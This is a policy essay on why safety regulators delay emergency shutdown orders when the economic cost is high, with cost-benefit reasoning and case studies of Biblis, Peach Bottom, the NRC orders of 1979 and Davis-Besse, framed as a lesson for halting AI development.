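# Why regulators delay emergency shutdown orders when the economic cost is high, and what this suggests for AI

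## What summary shutdown powers are and why using them is costly

A summary shutdown order is an official order to stop an activity immediately, before any hearing. The licensee, meaning the firm with permission to operate, must first switch off the reactor, ground its aircraft or withdraw its product, and may contest the order afterwards. Governments give these powers to the agencies that oversee nuclear plants, airlines, banks, food and medicines because an ordinary proceeding takes weeks or months, and some dangers develop faster than that. Officials rarely use the powers. In several well-documented cases, they had grounds to act, knew that a stop would be expensive, and let the activity continue. People who have studied those cases disagree about how much the expense contributed to the delay. Their disagreement bears on whether a government would halt the development of a dangerous AI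 system in time if doing so would cost the company, and much of the economy around it, a great deal of money.

Regulators also have gentler tools. A fine punishes a firm for what it has already done, and the plant can keep running while the firm contests it. A licence proceeding can end in a shutdown, but only after the firm has had a chance to respond. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposes to suspend a licence in the ordinary way, the licensee has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, and it can usually contest the order before the terms take effect, as NRC (2015) explained when it amended its procedures. In a negotiated shutdown, the firm agrees to stop, often on a date that suits it, and may offer temporary precautions (compensatory measures) in exchange for running a little longer. A licensee that consents to an NRC order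 gives up its right to a hearing and to court review, so the agency doesn't have to defend its evidence. Since a firm may agree to stop because it expects an order otherwise, the number of orders an agency issues understates how often the power mattered.

### Two legal tests

The NRC's power rests on one clause of 10 CFR 2.202, published in the eCFR as *Orders*. The Commission may make an order effective immediately, provided it states its reasons, when it judges that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires" or when the licensee broke the rules wilfully. The licensee can then ask the presiding officer, who acts as the agency's judge, to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and lacks adequate evidence. The licensee must present its evidence first. The NRC's staff must respond within five days, and they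 carry the burden of persuading the presiding officer that the evidence for the order is adequate.

The plant stays shut throughout. The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the motion, and a ruling for the licensee has no effect until the Commission has considered it.

Adequate evidence is much less than proof, and the wilfulness ground does not require a physical hazard. In 2005 an NRC licensing board upheld the immediate suspension of two licences that the Safety Light Corporation held for radioactive materials. NRC staff had given two alternative reasons: the company had wilfully failed to make monthly payments into a decommissioning fund, and the missed payments raised significant health and safety concerns. The board relied on the first reason, finding adequate evidence of wilfulness. The order that NRC staff drafted against the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001,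 but never issued, would have relied on the same rule.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American civil aviation, has an even looser test. Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) (*Regulations and orders*), the FAA's Administrator needs only to be "of the opinion" that an emergency related to safety in air commerce exists and requires immediate action. The Administrator may then issue orders at once, with or without notice and outside the usual rules of administrative procedure, but must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The FAA used this clause to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, in its order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). A day earlier, its acting head had seen "no basis" for doing so, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. An airline that defies such an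 order can lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals.

Both tests require an official to judge a danger, and neither mentions what a stop would cost an airline or a region's electricity customers. Cost can still affect the decision because both provisions use the word "may", which lets an official decide against an order even after concluding that the grounds for one exist. Economists call that choice forbearance.

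### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule gives the official somewhere to start. Let p be the chance of harm that a stop would prevent during the wait, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of the stop. Stopping now makes sense when

p × H > C

An immediate stop can remove only the risk of an accident during the wait, between today and the day when the owner would have repaired the plant anyway. Only that risk counts in deciding whether to order a stop, and it may be very small even if the plant's chance of an accident over its lifetime is frightening.

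Suppose a reactor has a suspected crack, and its owner plans to shut it for refuelling in 100 days and would repair any crack then. An accident would do $100 billion of damage (H), and engineers put the chance of one within the 100 days (p) at 1 in 1,000, so the expected damage, p × H, is $100 million. An immediate stop costs $20 million upfront, for the shutdown itself and for replacement power at short notice, plus $300,000 a day, for a total (C) of $50 million over the 100 days. The regulator should order the stop because it costs less than the expected damage. The break-even chance is C/H, or 1 in 2,000. If the engineers had put the risk below that, the regulator should have let the reactor run until its planned outage.

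Now add some news. A laboratory is going through data from the last inspection and will report in five days whether the crack exists. The engineers think there is one chance in ten that it does. Their overall figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore means 1 in 100 if the crack is there, and zero if it isn't. The regulator has two sensible options:

- Stop now, and lift the order on day five if there is no crack. This costs $20 million at the outset, $1.5 million for the five days, and a one-in-ten chance of another $28.5 million for the remaining 95 days. The expected total is about $24.4 million.
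- Wait five days, and stop only if there is a crack. The public carries five days of risk, worth $5 million, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a stop that costs $48.5 million. The expected total is about $9.9 million.

Waiting is now clearly better, although stopping immediately was clearly right when no news was expected. The wait is now five days instead of 100, so the risk is smaller, but stopping still costs $20 million at the outset, and that expense will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. The chance of an accident would have to be about four times higher for an immediate stop to be the better choice.

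That result depends on the cost being up-front. If the same $50 million were spread evenly over the 100 days, shutting down immediately would be better than waiting, because five days of shutdown would cost $2.5 million and five days of risk would still cost $5 million. When a regulator can halt and restart something cheaply, the prospect of new information is a poor reason to delay.

Officials can also misuse this reason without meaning to. Suppose the laboratory asks for five more days. By the same calculation, waiting is again worthwhile, and it will be at the next postponement too. After twenty such waits, 100 days have passed and the public has carried the full $100 million of risk that made the stop worthwhile. An official who waits for information should therefore set a date after which the stop goes ahead without it.

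Real officials don't have such precise inputs. A licensee can document C from its accounts, but the estimate of p may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which in the example is enough to turn a clear case for stopping the plant into a clear case for letting it run. There is also a moral objection to counting C at all. The plant's neighbours bear most of H, while the owner and its customers bear C, and an official may reasonably hold that no saving to the owner entitles anyone to expose the neighbours to the risk. The wording of both American tests also leaves C out.

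### What the official stands to lose

Even with perfect numbers, the official who signs the order faces blame rather than C or H themselves, and blame does not depend only on their size. The cost of a stop is certain, begins the same day, and falls on people who know who caused it. If the stop prevents an accident, nobody can show that the accident would have happened, or say when it would have occurred or whom it would have harmed.

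Political scientists have studied this asymmetry mostly in elected politicians. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although it estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Heads of safety agencies do not stand for election, so this pressure reaches them indirectly, through the ministers and legislators who control their agencies' budgets and appointments. It is probably weaker as a result, but still present.

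Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) describes a motive for delay that doesn't depend on voters. The regulator in their model wants a reputation as a capable monitor. Closing a failing bank suggests to the public that the monitoring was poor, so the regulator puts off the closure for longer than would be best for society. An inspector who approved a reactor last year is in a similar position if a crack is found in it this year. In the model, concern for reputation is enough to produce delay, but showing that it did so in a particular case requires evidence from that case.

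Regulators also get blamed for disasters they allowed, which encourages caution. In *Free to Choose*, Milton and Rose Friedman (1980) based much of their criticism of American drug regulation on this effect, concluding that drug regulators will be too cautious. An official who approves a drug that then kills people will see the deaths in the newspapers, but will hear very little after holding back a drug that would have saved lives, because the people who die without it seldom know it existed.

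The same mechanism can lead to both this caution and a reluctance to shut things down, because officials avoid mistakes whose victims people can see. Officials can hold back a new drug without the public seeing who is harmed by the delay, but if they ground an airline fleet already in service, the stranded passengers are easy to see.

The rule for stopping can also be written in terms of the official's own losses. Let B be what the official loses if the public blames them for a disaster, and b what they lose if it blames them for an expensive stop. A purely self-interested official acts only when p × B exceeds b. In the reactor example, the accident was 2,000 times as costly as the stop, so the right moment to act came at a risk of 1 in 2,000. The official's own losses don't differ by that much. If blame for a disaster is 20 times as bad for them as blame for a stop, they wait until the risk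 reaches 1 in 20. The figure of 20 is invented, but any ratio below 2,000 causes some delay. An accident elsewhere can change b overnight, because the public may then demand a stop, giving the same official reason to order one on very little evidence.

### Biblis: the legal price of haste

Something close to that happened in Germany in March 2011. Three days after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster began in Japan on 11 March, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a moratorium that would shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. On 18 March the environment ministry of the state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to stop the reactor Biblis A at once and forbade it to restart Biblis B, which was already down for maintenance. Nothing had gone wrong at Biblis. RWE complied but sued on 1 April. It maintained that both reactors met the safety requirements and that the government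 had no legal grounds for closing them, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*.

The Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry, sets out what the courts decided. On 27 February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court found the orders unlawful on two grounds, either of which would have sufficed. The first was that the ministry had not properly heard RWE before acting. The second was substantive, because the ministry had not met the conditions of the Atomic Energy Act clause it relied on, had exercised its discretion badly, and had chosen a disproportionate measure. Hesse sought leave to appeal, which the Federal Administrative Court refused on 20 December 2013. That court relied only on the missing hearing, a "substantial procedural error" in the words quoted by World Nuclear News' *German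 nuclear shutdown unlawful*, and did not examine whether the risk had justified the shutdown.

German law lets an authority skip the hearing in some circumstances, including urgency, but the parliament set up its inquiry on the basis that no such exception had applied. The ministry had had four days since the announcement to ask RWE for a reply. An American agency would not have had this problem, because the NRC's rule and the aviation statute both allow the hearing to come after the shutdown. It would still have had to defend its finding of danger, and an accident at a Japanese plant is weak evidence about the safety of a German one. American law also largely protects federal agencies from damages claims over discretionary decisions.

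Hesse had no such protection. RWE first spoke of claiming up to €200 million, and on 25 August 2014 it sued the state and the federal government for about €235 million. Other utilities had weaker cases. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestags, had advised in 2011 that operators could claim damages for unlawful orders only if they challenged those orders in court. EnBW had publicly declined to do so, and DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reported that a court rejected its €261 million claim for that reason. E.ON also lost, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*.

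RWE gave up its own claim as part of a bargain. In December 2016, while parliament was preparing a law on who would pay for nuclear waste, the utilities offered to drop 20 lawsuits worth a total of €800 million, according to DW's *Insincere offer from nuclear utilities* (2016). The following March, RWE's finance chief, Markus Krebber, told analysts that the company had agreed to withdraw the moratorium claim, according to RWE's *Q4 2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). Clean Energy Wire reports that the government later agreed to pay RWE €880 million, but that money was compensation for Germany's permanent exit from nuclear power, not for the moratorium.

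The order brought officials in Hesse years of litigation and a parliamentary inquiry into who was responsible. The Social Democrats demanded political consequences for Lucia Puttrich, the minister whose department had issued the order. The governing parties replied that the federal government was to blame for the order's substantive faults, and that in March 2011 a broad majority of the public and of the state parliament had wanted Biblis shut immediately.

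## Peach Bottom, 1987: a reactor shut within a week of a tip

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators were sleeping at the controls. The officials who closed Biblis could point to no fault at the plant, but the NRC had one that anybody could understand. The Philadelphia Electric Company operated two reactors at Peach Bottom, Unit 2 and Unit 3, of about 1,100 megawatts each. The NRC received a tip on a Tuesday and issued the shutdown order the following Tuesday.

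### From tip to order

Briefing papers filed with Gallo (1987), *Enforcement History*, describe the week day by day. On 24 March a confidential source told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. The NRC's Region I office couldn't yet tell whether this was true, so it kept inspectors at the plant around the clock until it could. Operators are unlikely to sleep in front of an inspector, so this probably also made waiting much less dangerous. Over the next two days investigators heard that operators read non-technical material on shift, that staff at every level of the shift were involved, and that managers knew. From Friday 27 to Sunday 29 March they interviewed more people and confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty.

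On 26 March somebody also told Joseph Gallagher, the company's vice president for nuclear operations, that control room staff appeared to sleep at their posts, but gave no names or times. The next day Gallagher sent a memo telling supervisors to relieve anyone who seemed to be asleep, suspend them at once and recommend their dismissal.

NRC staff delivered the order by hand at 11:30 a.m. on 31 March. The company had 36 hours to bring Unit 3 to cold shutdown, meaning the reactor's water is below boiling point. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling and had to stay off. Operators began reducing power on Unit 3 at 11:40, and it reached cold shutdown by midnight.

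Operators had been sleeping or inattentive on duty for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Witnesses said that all three operators were once asleep while the shift supervisor read a magazine. On another occasion, they said, the shift superintendent, the supervisor and two operators were asleep and the third operator was in a different room, which apparently left nobody awake at the controls. One superintendent slept for an hour and a half, and at other times the operators gathered around a computer to play a game. The NRC also found that plant managers either knew about the sleeping and inattention and condoned it, or should have known.

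Victor Stello, the NRC's most senior staff official, wrote the order. An American nuclear plant may run only if there is reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected, and Stello relied on that standard without trying to show that an accident was likely. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes the central passage. Stello wrote that the company knew or should have known that its operations staff were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and had failed to correct them. He was therefore "unable to determine that there is reasonable assurance" of safe operation, and he concluded that running the plant was "an immediate threat" to the public. The claim of an immediate threat is the most open to challenge, because the crew had been unfit for months without causing an accident. But under the reasonable assurance standard, Stello needed only to have lost confidence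 in the crew.

### Why the order was easy to issue

Investigators could test this evidence in days because witnesses had seen the sleeping themselves and their accounts agreed. Allegations about control rooms are often much weaker. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records one that the company's lawyer passed to the NRC in May 1987 about the NRC's own staff. A security investigator had heard from a technical adviser, who had heard from an operator, that the operator had twice woken a sleeping NRC inspector. The NRC asked its internal auditors to look into it, but nobody could have shut a reactor on a third-hand account.

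The people who collected the evidence also worked closely with the people who could act on it. The NRC's Office of Investigations, which investigates wrongdoing, is separate from the regional offices that supervise plants. In *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, Stello (1987) thanked the investigators and the regional staff for planning the inquiry together. He singled out Richard Matakas, an investigator who had interviewed witnesses through the weekend and taken the results straight to the regional staff. Stello wrote that this cooperation largely explained the agency's speed. A letter of thanks is bound to be generous, but the date of the investigators' finished report supports his claim. They did not deliver it until 9 December 1987, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). If the NRC had waited for it, Unit 3 could have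 run for another eight months.

Nobody had to calculate a risk either, because NRC rules forbid sleeping in the control room and nobody at the company argued that a sleeping crew was safe enough. The briefing papers filed with Gallo list four "key points of decision": the conduct was pervasive, it was long-standing, investigators had corroborated it extensively, and managers knew of it but had not been able to correct it. Cost is not on the list, but that is only modest evidence that it played no part, because the NRC drew up the list afterwards to brief Pennsylvania officials and was unlikely to have mentioned a worry about cost to them.

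The cost was easier to defend than usual. One of the two reactors was already off. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), opening an inquiry into who should pay, also noted that state law barred a utility from charging customers for replacement power if imprudent management had caused the outage. The commission calculated that replacement power for April 1987 had cost $5.85 million, or about $195,000 a day, and removed that sum from the company's rates. The company disputed the amount but said it would not ask customers to pay for any outage caused solely by the NRC's order. Most of the cost would therefore fall on a firm that had plainly brought the shutdown on itself. Officials who fear blame for an expensive shutdown have less reason to worry when the public blames someone else.

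### What the NRC knew before the tip

The NRC ordered the shutdown seven days after the tip, but it had known about trouble at Peach Bottom for years. Gallo listed 29 steps it took beyond routine enforcement between April 1981 and February 1987, including warning letters, formal conferences and fines. The violations ranged from poor radiation protection to safety systems left out of service by wrongly set valves.

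One of those steps followed an incident on 10 June 1985, when an NRC inspector saw the operator on duty at Unit 3's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. Thomas Murley, who headed the NRC's Region I in 1987, told Maryland's congressional delegation in 1988 that the operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector believe he was. The NRC held a conference with the company and asked how it would prevent a repetition, but took no enforcement action. It ordered the shutdown almost 22 months after the incident.

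In its periodic assessment of the plant in June 1986, the NRC found a complacent attitude towards procedures and little sign that managers were improving operations, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). That month the NRC also proposed a $200,000 fine because operators had withdrawn control rods in the wrong order, and Stello's office wrote to the company's chairman about the pattern of problems. Senior managers from the NRC and the company met in August, and the company began an improvement programme in December. Operators were already sleeping on shift by then, if the NRC's estimate of at least five months is right.

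The industry had also warned the company. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities fund to inspect one another's plants, told the company's chairman in January 1986 that standards at Peach Bottom were "unacceptably low", according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. In NRC's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987), the company's president, John Austin, told the commissioners that managers had recognised many of the plant's problems over the previous two or three years, partly through the institute's inspections.

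The fines were small enough for a utility to absorb. The NRC imposed six between March 1983 and February 1987, totaling $485,000, which would have bought about two and a half days of replacement power at the April 1987 rate. Only one earlier order had taken effect immediately, and it was mild and slow to come. According to the NRC's *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately*, the agency learned in November 1983 that operators were shutting the reactor down irregularly, by triggering the emergency insertion of control rods one at a time. Seven months later, it ordered the company to review its procedures while the plant kept running.

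There were two separate delays, one of which was a failure of detection. The NRC was slow to discover the sleeping, even though it kept three resident inspectors at Peach Bottom when most plants with two reactors had two. One likely reason is that utilities used to know when inspectors were coming. The shutdown led the NRC to begin allowing unannounced inspections, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

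The other delay occurred because the NRC tolerated a wider pattern of carelessness that it knew about, responding for four years with fines and meetings. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) examined five plants with chronic violations and found that the NRC had shut down none of them. In all but one case, the plant ran until an incident made operation impossible or the utility stopped it. GAO found that the NRC had no guidelines on when problems were serious enough for a shutdown, and that the commissioners could not agree on any. It did not blame economic pressure. The NRC's research director replied that shutdown decisions must depend on the individual plant. GAO accepted this but still wanted utilities to have clear signals.

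A count of violations would not have settled whether to shut the plant either. In GAO's 1989 comparison, Peach Bottom ranked below 15 other plants on the NRC's performance ratings, but only five plants had fewer inspection violations. The plant's record was already known and looked ordinary, but after the tip no official could defend failing to act on it.

### Two years shut

A few days after the order, the company's chairman, J. Lee Everett, told staff he guessed the plant would be closed for months. Unit 2 stayed shut until 22 May 1989 and Unit 3 until 11 December that year, according to Lochbaum. Only part of that time was due to the order, because the company also used the closure to replace large pipes on Unit 3, a job it had already planned.

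Much of the delay in restarting the plant came from a disagreement over what had gone wrong. A week after the order, an operations manager at the plant wrote to control room staff that their basic problem was "the NRC's perception of our casual attitude". In its first restart plan, submitted in August 1987, the company mainly blamed managers at the plant. NRC staff put the plan aside in October because it did not deal with the company's failure to find and correct its own problems. The company reorganised its head office and site staff, and eventually replaced everyone in the plant's chain of operations managers. Austin resigned as president in February 1988 and Everett retired in April, after the industry institute criticised the company again.

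In August 1988 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart, after the company had retrained every operator and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

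The closure cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Replacement power accounted for $168 million and a state penalty for $46 million, according to newspaper figures that Three Mile Island Alert collected. The record fine was about half of one per cent of the shutdown's cost. A utility undeterred by $485,000 in fines had good reason to fear another shutdown order.

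A cost of that size might also make an official hesitate before signing the next shutdown order, especially when nobody can say in advance how long the plant will stay shut. GAO judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable, but found that the agency had no criteria for what it or a utility must do before a closed plant could reopen. GAO recommended that the criteria include at least an approved plan of correction, inspections to check it, an independent review and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines that covered all four on 23 March 1990, as GAO later recorded.

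### Sleeping guards at the same plant, 2007

On 27 March 2007, almost exactly twenty years after the first tip, the NRC heard that security guards at Peach Bottom were routinely sleeping in the "ready room", where armed guards wait in case intruders enter the plant, and that managers knew. This time the NRC wrote to the plant's owner, by then Exelon, but not until 30 April. Exelon replied a month later that its guards were attentive.

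In June 2007 a guard told security managers about videos of colleagues asleep on duty, and the managers told the guard to stop filming. NRC inspectors visited in August and found no guards asleep. On 10 September a New York television station broadcast the videos, one of them filmed a month earlier. The NRC ended its investigation in February 2008 with a "White" finding, the second mildest of its four grades. The agency fined nobody and left both reactors running.

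Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, argues that the two cases involved the same conduct and that the NRC must have got one of them wrong. But the cases differ because an operator must notice and respond to reactor faults, whereas the guards in the ready room were a reserve, and other staff were watching the cameras and alarms. The NRC concluded that security at the plant had protected the public throughout, although the sleeping had weakened one layer of it.

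That difference can justify leaving the reactors running. It doesn't explain why the NRC at first relied on the owner's word, when in 1987 it had sent inspectors the same day and investigators within the week. It also doesn't explain why the NRC issued no fine, because in November 1988 it had fined Philadelphia Electric $50,000 over security failures at Peach Bottom that included sleeping guards, according to Three Mile Island Alert. Nothing in Lochbaum's account suggests that the cost of a shutdown influenced the NRC in 2007. The slower inquiry alone could explain the weaker response, since the NRC had no strong evidence until a television station broadcast it.

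### Not the first: the orders of March 1979

The NRC had ordered reactors to shut down before 1987. On 13 March 1979 it issued immediately effective orders against five in the eastern United States: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Some accounts still treat the 1987 order as unique, and Three Mile Island Alert wrongly calls it the "first and only occasion" on which the NRC ordered a nuclear plant to shut down. It does seem to have been the first order to close a plant over the conduct of its staff.

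The 1979 orders concerned a mistake in arithmetic. An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time, and engineers calculate the load from each motion separately, then combine the two. Stone & Webster, which had designed the plants, had used a computer program that added the loads with their plus and minus signs, so one could cancel the other. If the sideways shaking put a load of +10 on a pipe support and the vertical shaking put a load of −8 on it, the program would give a total of 2. Since the engineers did not know how the two motions were timed, they should have added the loads without their signs, which gives 18, or taken the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 12.8. The program's total is less than a sixth of either figure.

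The timing at Beaver Valley resembles Peach Bottom's. The plant's owner first told the NRC about a design error on 26 October 1978, and NRC staff asked repeatedly why two programs gave such different results, without getting a useful answer. The owner explained the cause at a meeting on 8 March 1979. By the next day the NRC knew that four other reactors were affected, and its staff spent the weekend and Monday in Stone & Webster's offices checking the calculations. On Tuesday the NRC's director of reactor regulation, Denton (1979), gave the owners 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, with any hearing to follow. The NRC acted five days after understanding the problem, but four and a half months after first hearing of an error. In a later letter, the NRC said it was troubled by how long the discovery had taken.

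The five orders shut down at most three running reactors, because Beaver Valley's owner had already stopped that reactor on 9 March and Surry 2 was off for repairs. Even so, the case shows that the NRC can order a shutdown quickly when no pipe has broken and there has been no misconduct. As at Peach Bottom, the NRC had learned that something it had assumed when it licensed the plants was false, and it could say so without estimating the chance of an accident. At Davis-Besse in 2001, the argument was about how likely an accident was.

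Denton discussed the costs publicly in 1979, telling reporters that the closures might cause local power shortages, would probably raise electricity bills, and would mean burning more oil when supplies were already short (Fort Myers News-Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down*, 1979). He added that the law did not allow the NRC to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions. The closures also dragged on. NRC staff expected Surry to restart by early June at best, but on 6 June its owner had still not submitted the new calculations.

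Devanney, a blogger critical of nuclear regulation, estimates that the shutdown cost consumers about $350 million over three months. He argues that any sane comparison of costs and benefits would have left the reactors running until their next planned outage, and claims that only the largest earthquake on record would have endangered the pipes. But the NRC had found that in a few systems the calculated stress exceeded the limit even in a weaker earthquake, one that might well occur during a plant's lifetime.

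His argument still partly holds after that correction. If such an earthquake strikes each of the four sites once in 40 years, the chance that one of the sites is hit within three months is about 1 in 40. If an accident would cost $100 billion, as in the earlier reactor example, about one such earthquake in seven would have to cause one for a $350 million stop to be worth its cost. That is a lot to assume about pipes that had only exceeded a design limit. These inputs are rough, and a different accident cost would change the answer. But according to Devanney, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a Senate hearing that the agency had not tried to calculate the price of the shutdown, because its responsibility was safety regardless of cost.

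## Davis-Besse, 2001: how a drafted shutdown order was dropped

In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, on Lake Erie in Ohio, because they thought its reactor probably had cracks that could cause a serious leak. The NRC never issued the order. Instead it accepted an offer from the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to stop the reactor by 16 February 2002, about seven weeks after the date in the draft. When the NRC closed plants in 1979 and 1987, it already knew what was wrong. At Davis-Besse nobody had seen a crack, and nobody could look for one while the reactor was running, so the NRC had to judge the danger from cracks at other plants and from a calculation.

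### How a cracked nozzle could cause an accident

A reactor like the one at Davis-Besse holds its fuel and cooling water in a steel vessel, at about 600°F (315°C) and nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel's lid is a steel dome more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid. Each is about four inches wide, and most house the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack under stress in hot water.

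A crack that runs along the length of a nozzle lets water seep out but is unlikely to break it, whereas one that runs around the nozzle can sever it. If that happened, the pressure in the vessel would shoot the nozzle out of the lid, leaving a hole two to four inches wide. Emergency pumps would replace the escaping water from an outdoor tank. Before the tank ran dry, operators would have to switch the pumps by hand to the water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. If the pumps failed or the operators made a mistake, the fuel could overheat and melt.

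The NRC had known for more than a decade that nozzles cracked, but treated this as a slow-developing problem because the cracks ran lengthwise. In spring 2001 the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, some extending nearly halfway around. Babcock & Wilcox had built Oconee's three reactors and the one at Davis-Besse.

### From a request to a draft order

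In early August 2001 the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to reactor owners. It asked those with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting longer, according to GAO's 2004 report on the case. A bulletin only requests information, so the NRC would need an order to enforce the date. The NRC had no technical reason for choosing 31 December. Brian Sheron, the NRC manager who later decided the case, told three nuclear engineering professors consulting for GAO that the deadline could just as easily have been the end of February or March.

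FirstEnergy replied in September that it would inspect the nozzles when the reactor next stopped for refuelling, at the end of March 2002. It argued that the reactor met the NRC's requirements and that videos of earlier inspections showed no sign of leaking nozzles. But those inspections had covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Many of the others were hidden by white deposits of boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction. FirstEnergy blamed the deposits on leaks elsewhere. These details come from *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002), which reconstructs the case from internal NRC e-mails and memos. Gunter and Lochbaum each worked for a group critical of the NRC, and their commentary is hostile, but they quote the documents at length.

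Evidence of cracking at other plants grew during the autumn. By November, owners had found cracked and leaking nozzles at all six of the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and cracks running around the nozzles at three of them. At five of those reactors, 16 nozzles had leaked in about 15 years of combined operation, which implied roughly one new leak a year at a similar reactor. FirstEnergy's own analyses suggested that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. After a public meeting on 8 November, the company's vice president, Guy Campbell, agreed with an NRC analyst that at least one was leaking.

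Davis-Besse's licence prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel and required a shutdown within 36 hours of finding one. NRC managers decided they couldn't enforce this rule without direct proof of a leak. GAO called this a Catch-22, because proof required an inspection and the plant had to shut down to be inspected. The managers were also demanding more than the NRC's own rule on immediate orders, which requires adequate evidence, not certainty. Staff therefore based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition instead of a confirmed leak, and nobody in the agency objected to the draft on legal grounds.

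The staff also needed a way to decide whether the condition was bad enough. GAO had pointed out in 1987 that the NRC had no guidelines for shutting down a plant, and it still had none. The staff borrowed a guide for judging requests to change a licence, which contains five safety principles. As they applied it, Davis-Besse could run past December only if it would:

- meet the current requirements for inspecting the lid;
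- keep its defence in depth, meaning several separate barriers between the fuel and the public;
- keep sufficient safety margins;
- add little to the chance of an accident that damages the fuel;
- allow the owner to monitor the lid and nozzles.

In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant satisfied only the first of the guide's five principles. The existing requirements let owners inspect the lid without removing its insulation, so an owner could comply with them and still miss cracked nozzles. The staff therefore couldn't confirm that the barriers, margins or monitoring were adequate. On the fourth principle, they found that the risk was close to an unacceptable level and the estimate was very uncertain. Applicants are supposed to satisfy all five principles, but the guide gives no instructions for a plant that is already running and fails some of them.

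Other owners agreed to stop their reactors. On 28 September Sheron told the owners of four reactors, including Davis-Besse, by telephone that their plans were inadequate. Dominion owned two of the four, North Anna 2 and Surry 2. By 18 October it had agreed to stop North Anna 2 before the end of the year. On 24 October an NRC manager told staff to finish the draft order by 2 November, and on that day Dominion agreed to stop Surry 2 as well. Gunter and Lochbaum attribute Dominion's decisions to the threat of an order, which seems right, since the NRC had planned to include both reactors in it. The owner of another reactor, D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, proposed to stop in mid-January. The NRC accepted because the reactor had already been off for about a month that autumn, which left the cracks less time to grow.

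On 31 October NRC managers decided that the order should take effect on 31 December instead of immediately. Sheron wrote two weeks later that "we could have made an argument for immediate shutdown" but that the agency was using its discretion. Another manager, John Zwolinski, said an immediate order would be "punitive" because a plant might sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment. Gunter and Lochbaum call the delay the fundamental mistake. They exaggerate a little, because the equipment shortage was a real reason to wait a few weeks. But a regulator that accepts a danger until 31 December will struggle to explain why it can't accept it for longer, and FirstEnergy had been questioning the date since 1 October.

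The staff kept preparing the order. At the public meeting on 8 November, they told FirstEnergy that they had too little information to conclude that there was reasonable assurance of adequate protection, the standard Stello had relied on at Peach Bottom. On 21 November, Samuel Collins, who headed the NRC's reactor office, sent the draft order to William Travers, the agency's most senior staff official. The commissioners had received it by the end of the month.

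### The last week of November

The NRC then told FirstEnergy that the order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, about six weeks earlier than it had planned, and to take several precautions in the meantime.

On 27 November Richard Barrett, an NRC official, compared the possible shutdown dates by how much a crack would grow before each. He counted one month at the normal temperature as one unit of growth. Stopping on 31 December would allow one unit, and stopping on 31 March four. FirstEnergy's new offer, which included running the reactor slightly cooler, would allow about 2.1, and Barrett called this "a pretty good compromise". But he measured the offer partly against the date FirstEnergy had first asked for, and a company can make any later offer look better by that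 method if it starts with a more distant date.

Sheron called a meeting of technical staff and managers on 28 November. He asked whether the staff could accept operation until 16 February, and three objected. According to GAO's consultants, he then asked instead whether anyone thought the plant was not safe to operate until then. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted the date.

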